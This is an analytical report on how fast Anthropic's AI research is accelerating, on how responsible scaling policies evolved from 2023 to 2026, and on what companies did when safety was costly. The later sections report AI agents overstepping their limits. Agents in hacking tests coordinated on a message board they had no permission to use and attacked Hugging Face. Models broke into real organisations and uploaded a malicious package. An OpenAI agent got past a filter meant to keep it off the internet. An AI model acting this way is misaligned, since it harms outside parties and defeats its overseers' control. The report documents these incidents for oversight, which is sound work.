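METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The Associated Press reported the finding alongside Amodei's September call for the industry to slow down, and Scripps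 News ran the story as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It found that Anthropic's best scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), different analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's early scores were unusually low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

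The AI newsletter writer thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a pattern of steady progress with a single jump at the Mythos model. Adding the unreleased internal models makes that reading much harder to defend.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the speedup. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff using the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Those figures came from interviews and informal polls and should be heavily discounted. If everybody were 12 times as productive at what matters, the company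 would presumably have more than doubled its pace. In May, METR (2026) had objected that a similar staff survey was weak evidence, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

Outsiders can't check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish, now Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to verify. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that publishing the causes of the speedup would give away commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a reasonable concern, and a more cautious position than he and his co-authors took when they published the scaling laws in 2020.

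A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which Anthropic had denied in August. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build.

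METR's finding of a speedup at Anthropic is bad news for anyone who hoped that a safety-minded company would move slowly. It doesn't show that Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals, because METR hasn't published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google, which also have AI that can help with research. But effective altruism also helped make the speedup public. METR, a safety non-profit that grew out of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, asked for access, and Anthropic, which has EA roots, let it see more than most companies have shown their critics.

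### The "moderate accelerationist" critique

Some critics in the safety community call Amodei and his collaborators "moderate accelerationists". They accept that the group cared about safety, but argue that its choices kept speeding up AI and that the safety reasons for those choices didn't hold up.

- They scaled up GPT at OpenAI. Critics say the claim that progress was inevitable came from the people who were making it happen. Defenders answer that Google had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT, and had the chips, data and researchers to scale it.
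- They founded a rival and competed on capabilities. The usual reply is that safety research needs frontier models, though that is a better argument for having access to them than for building them.
- They promoted weak rules. On this account, responsible scaling policies let companies keep scaling under rules they wrote themselves, and Anthropic tried to soften SB 1047, a California safety bill. Christiano, who backed the policies, replied that they were no substitute for regulation and would make it more likely.
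- They worked with the military, through a 2024 partnership with the data company Palantir. The critics see this as a breach of safety in itself. It has little to do with speed, except as a source of income and a spur to rivals.
- They campaigned on speculative dangers with cheap remedies and neglected present harms that would cost money to fix. This is the weakest part, at least as a general claim, since the jailbreak classifiers were expensive to run.

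The first reply is right up to a point. Google had the ingredients for something like GPT-3, which makes it likely that somebody would have built it. This is much weaker evidence that somebody would have released something like ChatGPT at the same time, because Google had a chatbot and was not releasing it.

A more basic disagreement is whether speeding up AI is harmful. The fullest versions of the critique assume a pessimistic view of alignment, under which almost any acceleration is a net loss. Someone who thinks alignment is hard but solvable can reply that earlier models gave researchers more time to study real systems, and that the benefits of AI in medicine and elsewhere also come sooner.

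Even so, "faster isn't necessarily worse" has become hard for Anthropic to argue. Its chief executive has asked the industry to slow down, and McCandlish wrote that the pace of progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". The argument works better for 2020 than for 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* warns that each faster generation now leaves less time to check a model before it helps build the next one.

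### How many months?

Most of the figures in this argument are guesses, and it helps to separate them from the few with a method.

| Estimate | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years | Critics of the "moderate accelerationists" | Guess |
| ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra capabilities investment | Habryka | Guess |
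| Avoiding a hardware overhang was worth more than the safety work that slower progress would have allowed | Christiano | Guess |
| A rival could train a model larger than GPT-3 about seven months after its publication | Gopher's training dates | Dated events, but DeepMind had seen GPT-3 |
| Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 | METR | Benchmark scores, with a stated confidence interval |
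| The same, with other developers' models included: 1.4 times | Bot Mutiny, summarising METR | Benchmark scores |

At METR's ratio, a company makes 1.9 years of progress in one year and ends up about 11 months ahead of its old trend, with a confidence interval of 6 to about 22 months. At 1.4 times, the gain is about 5 months. But this compares Anthropic with its own past, and most of the gain seems to come from AI tools that other companies also have, so it doesn't measure the movement's contribution to the race.

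The relevant comparison is with a world in which the EA-linked researchers had stayed out of scaling, and the evidence gives only a loose range for the time lost. A well-funded rival needed seven months to follow OpenAI's example, and a rival without that example would probably have taken longer. The critics' "few years" is possible if Google had kept its chatbots private, though it looks high given PaLM. In the earlier worked example, which used invented numbers, losing nine months was enough to cancel the benefit of the safety work. Most of this range is above nine months.

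## Policy texts: responsible scaling policies from 2023 to 2026

The months lost to acceleration would matter less if frontier companies had to stop whenever their models became too dangerous. Responsible scaling policies were an attempt to make them stop, and people close to effective altruism (EA) devised the first ones. The policies are public and dated, so they show what each company promised and when it changed those promises, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the company kept them.

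### How a policy works

Under a responsible scaling policy, if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, the company needs a certain safeguard, and if the safeguard isn't ready, the company has to wait. Anthropic borrowed the structure from the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and calls its grades of protection AI Safety Levels, or ASLs.

Its rule on chemical and biological weapons is a good example.

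1. The threshold, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is an AI system that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
2. The company tests how much a model helps with such work. From October 2024 it also had to make a positive case that the model was well short of the threshold, so any doubt counted against the model.
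3. If it couldn't make that case, it needed ASL-3 protections. Some of these prevent misuse, such as the constitutional classifiers, and others make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
4. If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic couldn't release the model or train a stronger one unless temporary measures did the same job. If those failed too, it was to withdraw the model or, as a last resort, delete the weights.

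The fourth step made the policy more than a testing plan. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

A model can also gain abilities between tests. Anthropic's first version therefore used tests designed to give a warning while the model was still about six times short of the threshold in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The company repeated the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model shouldn't have been able to cross the threshold unnoticed. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support such a precise figure.

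### From one company to twelve

ARC Evals, the group that became METR, worked on the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. Anthropic consulted it and published the first such policy on 19 September. ARC Evals published a general proposal a week later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR claims credit for the concept.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, under which it graded models from low to critical in several areas of risk, after accounting for safeguards. OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or below, and could further develop only those that scored high or below. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before an international AI summit in Seoul.

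At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish policies of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. According to the 2024 edition of METR's comparison, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed policies.

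Four more companies signed later, and METR's latest count is twelve companies with a policy. Of the other eight signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six with nothing published: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on its own devices. METR doesn't endorse the policies it lists, so its count doesn't measure their quality.

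The twelve policies share a fairly modest core, in which the companies say how they will test for severe risks, secure their models against theft, limit misuse and hold themselves to account. Accountability was the least developed part of the first three policies. The companies planned to test models before release, during training and afterwards, but they said only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or outsiders.

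### Did Anthropic cause the spread?

According to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a summary of a company announcement, Anthropic says its policy pushed OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones and influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union, some of which now require such policies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeats his claim that recruits carry good practices from one company to another, and adds that customers and the media sometimes spread them too. He also concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

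The dates fit his account but don't establish it. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2023 that it was writing a policy, five weeks after Anthropic published its own. The first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, was six days away, and the British government had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. OpenAI could have been responding to Anthropic, to the government, or to both.

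Governments probably deserve most of the credit for the later adopters. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published policies in February 2025, the month of the Paris deadline, and competition for recruits wouldn't explain why they did so at the same time.

But the governments needed something to ask companies for. "Responsible capability scaling" was first on the list of practices Britain recommended before the Bletchley summit, and ARC Evals was already working with the government's AI taskforce. Earlier in 2023, researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC had written a joint paper on testing models for extreme risks. The idea moved through a small network of people, many of them with EA ties, and the defenders' case depends little on whether Anthropic or METR passed it on. On this evidence, EA-linked people supplied the idea and wrote the first example, and governments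 turned it into an industry norm.

OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities, with ARC's help, before releasing it in March 2023. Companies would probably have gone on doing some testing even without these policies, since a scandal is bad for business. They had less reason to promise to stop development, because a company that stops can lose its place in the market. That promise seems to be the effective altruist network's most distinctive contribution, and it is also the part of the policies that has weakened most.

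### What if a rival doesn't bother?

The weakening shows up in what each company allows itself to do when a competitor is less careful.

| Date | Policy | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe is imminent |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones, while admitting the overall risk and pressing the US government to act |
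| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, second version | Make its use of the framework's protocols depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, second version | Adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Carry on developing, since the strictest safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry |

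OpenAI's clause drew the most attention when it appeared, but Anthropic had put a similar one in a footnote six months earlier. OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

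A decent argument for such clauses is that if anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, a second company protects hardly anybody by withholding the same explanation. The argument is weaker when the rival's model is hard to get or hard to misuse, because a second unprotected model then gives attackers another chance.

These clauses also work against the race to the top, Amodei's theory that the best practices spread from company to company. If three companies each reserve the right to relax their standards when a fourth cuts corners, one careless company can lower standards at the other three.

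### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that risk depends on what every developer does, and that if one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to MarketNews,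 it had also found that dangerous abilities arrive more gradually than the old thresholds assumed, and that one company could hardly meet the highest security levels alone.

Anthropic described its earlier policy as a promise to keep its own risk acceptable whatever others did. That description is slightly overstated, because a 2024 footnote made an exception for one dangerous situation. Still, a promise with that exception is much stronger than a policy that never promises the safeguard.

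The strongest evidence for critics is Anthropic's admission that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", which means the company gave up the promise before keeping it had forced a long pause. The timing also invites suspicion. On 10 February the company said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and two weeks later it replaced the policy. A fair reply is that a company would discover that its rules didn't work at just such a point.

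Some of the critics' case is about trust. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some concluded that no company's safety promises are worth much. Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank with EA-linked funding, worry in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that rivals will use the change as an excuse. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, another EA-funded group, published "MisAnthropic", a statement accusing Anthropic of trading on its reputation while retreating from its commitments. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists two Nobel laureates among the statement's supporters, but also a co-founder of the rival company xAI. The Future of Life Institute's panel has made a similar complaint about "moving goalposts".

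The collective action argument deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. In the 2013 model of the race, with three companies, enmity 1, µ at 1 and all capabilities known, the risk of disaster is 75%. If the leader drops out, the average risk stays at 75%, because the gap between the remaining two is on average as large as the gap between the top two was. If the company in second place drops out, the risk falls to 50%. Dropping out never raises the average risk in this version of the model. Anthropic therefore needs a further premise, that it is more careful than the companies it would leave behind, or that its research and influence protect everyone. Both may be true, but they are claims about Anthropic's merits, which are the point in dispute.

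### What replaced it

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that others would do the same, it must publish that reasoning. If the reasoning plays a major role, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trust's members own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. Christiano was one of the first members.

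An appendix on competitors still contains two promises to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
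- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

If one careless company is close behind, neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. The race model predicts that companies will cut the most corners in this situation, which is probably also the most likely one.

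Defenders of version 3.0 can say that honest, limited promises are better than ambitious ones that a company will break. The reports are also useful, since METR could publicly dispute Anthropic's reading of its own threshold only because there was a detailed report to examine. But even an excellent report doesn't prevent a company from taking the risk it describes.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its policy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he says the framework puts no binding limits on how the company uses models internally. Anthropic does state in its policy that it addresses legal requirements in other documents. If Calvin is right, regulators can enforce a different text from the one the public reads.

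### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February 2026. Some changes added oversight, such as letting the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and requiring the company to disclose when it has removed material from them. Others rewrote the thresholds. The one for automated research shows how hard it is to write a threshold that people can recognise when they reach it.

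Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress compared with the fastest sustained pace the company has seen without much help from AI. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms together normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, a doubled pace would give an 81-fold improvement.

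On 8 July 2026 the company added that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even when AI has made it much faster than it would otherwise have been. It reasons that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement, and that steady progress may simply continue. That reasoning is coherent, but the change narrowed the definition a week before 15 July, when METR thinks the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, but that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold of 2 had not yet been reached. After a later METR study, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had been, according to thezvi. The confidence interval in that study extends well above and below 2, so the benchmark scores can't settle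 whether the threshold had been reached.

Anthropic declared in its November share filing that the threshold had been met, but Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though the company wasn't certain.

The declaration does not trigger a halt. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for trouble, examine its models for misalignment, and publish the results with outside review. The policy includes security that could withstand most operations by leading states only in its recommendations for the industry. In the 2025 version, the nearest equivalent threshold required at least that level of protection, and Anthropic had promised not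 to train further models without it. The old threshold was defined differently, and Anthropic might not have judged that it had been met, but this is still the clearest example of what the rewrite changed in practice.

### Checking the promises

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The entry for October 2024 lists four ways the company fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Tests in one area weren't designed to provide the sixfold margin, and the company changed a set of tasks without amending the policy.

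Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk. Few companies publish such lists, but nobody outside Anthropic could have compiled this one from the policy alone. In two of the cases Anthropic also relaxed the rule, extending the interval between tests from three months to six in one and dropping the margin in the other.

In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the biological threat involves large numbers of users, who are more likely to get past the safeguards with a jailbreak than by having an employee steal the model. The explanation is plausible, but the company could say it met the standard partly because it had just changed it.

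Outside review is supposed to fill this gap. Under the current policy, Anthropic must choose reviewers with no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff, a serious restriction in a field as small as AI safety. It can't limit what they publish, except for confidential information. Yet in October 2026 Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of its misalignment risks, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. The veto power didn't necessarily break the policy, which strictly requires a full review only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. METR expects better terms in future.

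Anthropic mostly grades its own progress on the roadmap. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic compared the system with its own bug bounties and judged that it had reached the goal.

A policy can also understate what a company will do. In April 2026 Anthropic added a reminder that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it, and in November it paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Someone who had read only the policy would not have predicted either step. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed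 limit’ on AI*), so the company again asks more of the industry than of itself.

About once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review doesn't assess results, so a reviewer who finds that the company published every report on time doesn't have to consider whether it should have trained the next model.

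## Company conduct: what was done when safety was costly

Promising safety is easy for a company until keeping the promise means giving up money or time. If its safety work is mainly for show, we should expect the company to drop it at that point. The best test of the safety-washing charge is therefore what companies did when safety conflicted with commercial advantage. It matters how much they gave up and whether outsiders can confirm it. If rivals with few links to effective altruism (EA) did the same, the movement probably deserves little of the credit, unless those rivals were copying a company with stronger links.

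### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, saying it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not concluded that it had. Nobody outside the company could have proved that the model needed the protections, so Anthropic could easily have interpreted its test results as showing that they were unnecessary.

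The classifiers raised computing costs somewhat and made Claude refuse a few more harmless questions, which was a modest burden. Anthropic released the model and the safeguards together, so the case doesn't show whether it would have held back a finished product. Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard eight days before the release.

OpenAI took a similar step two months later, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution and switched on the safeguards its framework required. xAI released Grok 4 the same month without a safety report. It published one in August, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic complained publicly. So the two companies with a history of EA staff and money did better than the one without. Many of OpenAI's EA-linked safety researchers had left by then, which suggests that a company can still follow a written policy after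 the people who pressed for it leave.

### Restricting Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at breaking into software. Krishan (2026) writes in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Mythos found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 a run. Anthropic's scaling policy had no threshold for hacking, so it didn't require the company to restrict the release.

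If Amodei is right that holding the model back from February to June used up a good part of a several-month lead, this is one of the biggest sacrifices Anthropic has made for safety. But the estimate is his own, and Tech Trenches complains that he offered it in October, well afterward. The restriction also had some commercial value, since it advertised how powerful the model was.

It is hard to tell how long Anthropic would have stayed cautious if left to itself. According to Krishan, the US Commerce Department suspended the model's successor within days of its release.

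Rivals later imposed similar restrictions. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, and later that month Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted initial access. They may have followed Anthropic's example, as the race to the top predicts, but they may also have reacted to the same danger and the same government. Google's links to EA are also weak. Anthropic can safely claim only that it went first, by about five months.

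### The Pentagon's demand

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and lost the contract. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. OpenAI soon reached an agreement with the Pentagon and said it had kept similar limits.

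Outsiders can confirm this refusal, unlike Amodei's estimate of what Mythos cost, because the other party was a hostile government department with no reason to make Anthropic look good.

Krishan writes that the *Washington Post* reported a link between Claude and the American campaign in Iran, including a strike on a school in Minab that killed around 120 girls on the first day. Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that even such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a person still made the final decision. If the reports are right, losing the contract did not immediately end the military's use of Claude.

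Anthropic made a real sacrifice to defend its limits, but this is consistent with letting AI help choose targets, because the limits are narrow and allow it. Sabina Nong, who gathered the evidence for the Future of Life Institute's safety index, pointed out to Krishan that the limits forbid kinds of use, not bad outcomes. If Claude picked the wrong building by mistake, nobody would have broken a rule. People who took "safest AI company" to mean that Claude wouldn't help kill anyone have reason to feel misled.

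EA's part in this is doubtful. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once barred military use and reversed course between 2024 and 2026, so EA links didn't stop companies from taking defence work. Google also refused defence work without any EA influence when it gave up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage in 2018 after its staff protested.

### Tests that reached real targets

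The worst failures of 2026 had little to do with greed. They happened while companies were testing how well their models could hack.

In July, agents that OpenAI was running in one such test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had no permission to use. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to understand how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that agents in the swarm sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The attack harmed hardly anyone, but he thought a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe.

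Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Mythos 5 also uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

| | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's breaches |
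|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | From April onwards |
| Who told the public first | Hugging Face, the victim, on 16 July | Anthropic, on 30 July |
| When the company took responsibility | On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably to blame | In the same announcement |
| Who investigated from outside | METR and Redwood Research, with reports on 26 August | METR, in an eight-week inquiry that Anthropic announced in September |

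Anthropic did better on disclosure, because OpenAI disclosed only after the victim had. But some of Anthropic's breaches were more than three months old, so the company had either failed to notice them or kept quiet. It published them ten days after OpenAI's discovery, and the Hugging Face attack probably prompted it to check its own records.

Amodei acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry. Meta and Google, which have fewer EA links than Anthropic, also had incidents. The number of known incidents can't be used to rank the companies, because a company that runs more hacking tests or checks its logs more carefully will find more. The incidents do show that having staff who fear catastrophe, as Anthropic does, doesn't prevent elementary mistakes in setting up a test.

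EA has a stronger claim to credit for the investigations. METR has its roots in the movement and Redwood has had grants from Open Philanthropy, so the movement had helped train and pay the outsiders OpenAI needed to read the traces of 1,200 agents. Government institutes could have done some of this work, though perhaps not within six weeks.

Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) treats the same links as a defect, arguing that METR can't judge Anthropic fairly because METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had close ties to EA as a student and Christiano once shared a house with Amodei. The article is openly partisan and gives no example of METR being lenient with anyone, and METR's later finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace did not favour the company. The worry is still reasonable, and Anthropic acknowledges it in its own rules for choosing reviewers.

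### The pauses of August and September

After the July attack, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It announced the two-week pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted hacking tests run by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

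OpenAI paused work again in September. According to its own report, an agent in a training run on 20 September got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run, paused other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

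Judging by public information, OpenAI's pauses were broader than Anthropic's, although OpenAI has lost most of its best-known EA-linked staff. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security, but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Companies therefore stop when their models embarrass or frighten them, whatever their links to EA. At most, EA could have helped them recognise the danger sooner, and the pauses can't be evidence of that because they came after the damage.

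### The promise of embedded evaluators

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, shortly after one of his researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned in protest. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because of the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one in that attack could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

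His plan had three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

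Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The other two require nothing of it until somebody else agrees, and might even be in its interest. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) pointed out that the company calling for a slower race was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A plan that ruins the companies that follow it won't last, so this isn't sinister, but it means that his support for coordination is weak evidence that he would accept commercial losses for safety.

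Amodei also wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. This fits what Anthropic has always argued, that safety research needs frontier models. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because it means the right time to slow down came just after the company had taken the lead.

The first step, embedded evaluation, makes it possible to check the others, and Amodei compared it with regulators' practice of placing supervisors inside banks. Six days after the essay, Anthropic named its first evaluator, Faculty, a branch of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also admitted that nobody had yet set standards for what such evaluators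 should see or how they should report. Accenture is not a disinterested judge of whether AI is safe, because it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI.

In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A few days later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced better terms for METR, an outside evaluator. Six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models stayed off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, and METR may object to them in public without revealing the redacted material.

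Anthropic has set up three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR does but may publish without permission, subject to the same kind of redactions. Those in the lowest tier look into narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

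In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the original commitment excellent but thought it had "not entirely survived contact with reality". He blamed the practical difficulty of protecting intellectual property more than bad faith. His assessment seems about right for METR, which got most of what Amodei had described, but too kind for the lowest tier, where the company still decides what the public learns.

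Redactions will probably remain the main weakness. METR's report on Anthropic's speed of development, which McCandlish has said was separate from the embedded evaluators, showed how much a company can redact. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that readers had to trust METR's judgement more than they should have.

Competition did help spread the idea. Within days, Altman said that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Later in September, several companies, including some with few EA links, signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. The race to the top predicts that companies will publicly match a rival's demanding safety practices, and Altman's response is perhaps the best example since the scaling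 policies. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, then sought control over publication, so it may have matched Anthropic's resistance to the promise as well as the promise itself.

### Six weeks

In his second essay, of 30 November, Amodei announced something closer to an actual sacrifice. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and the company would extend it if necessary.

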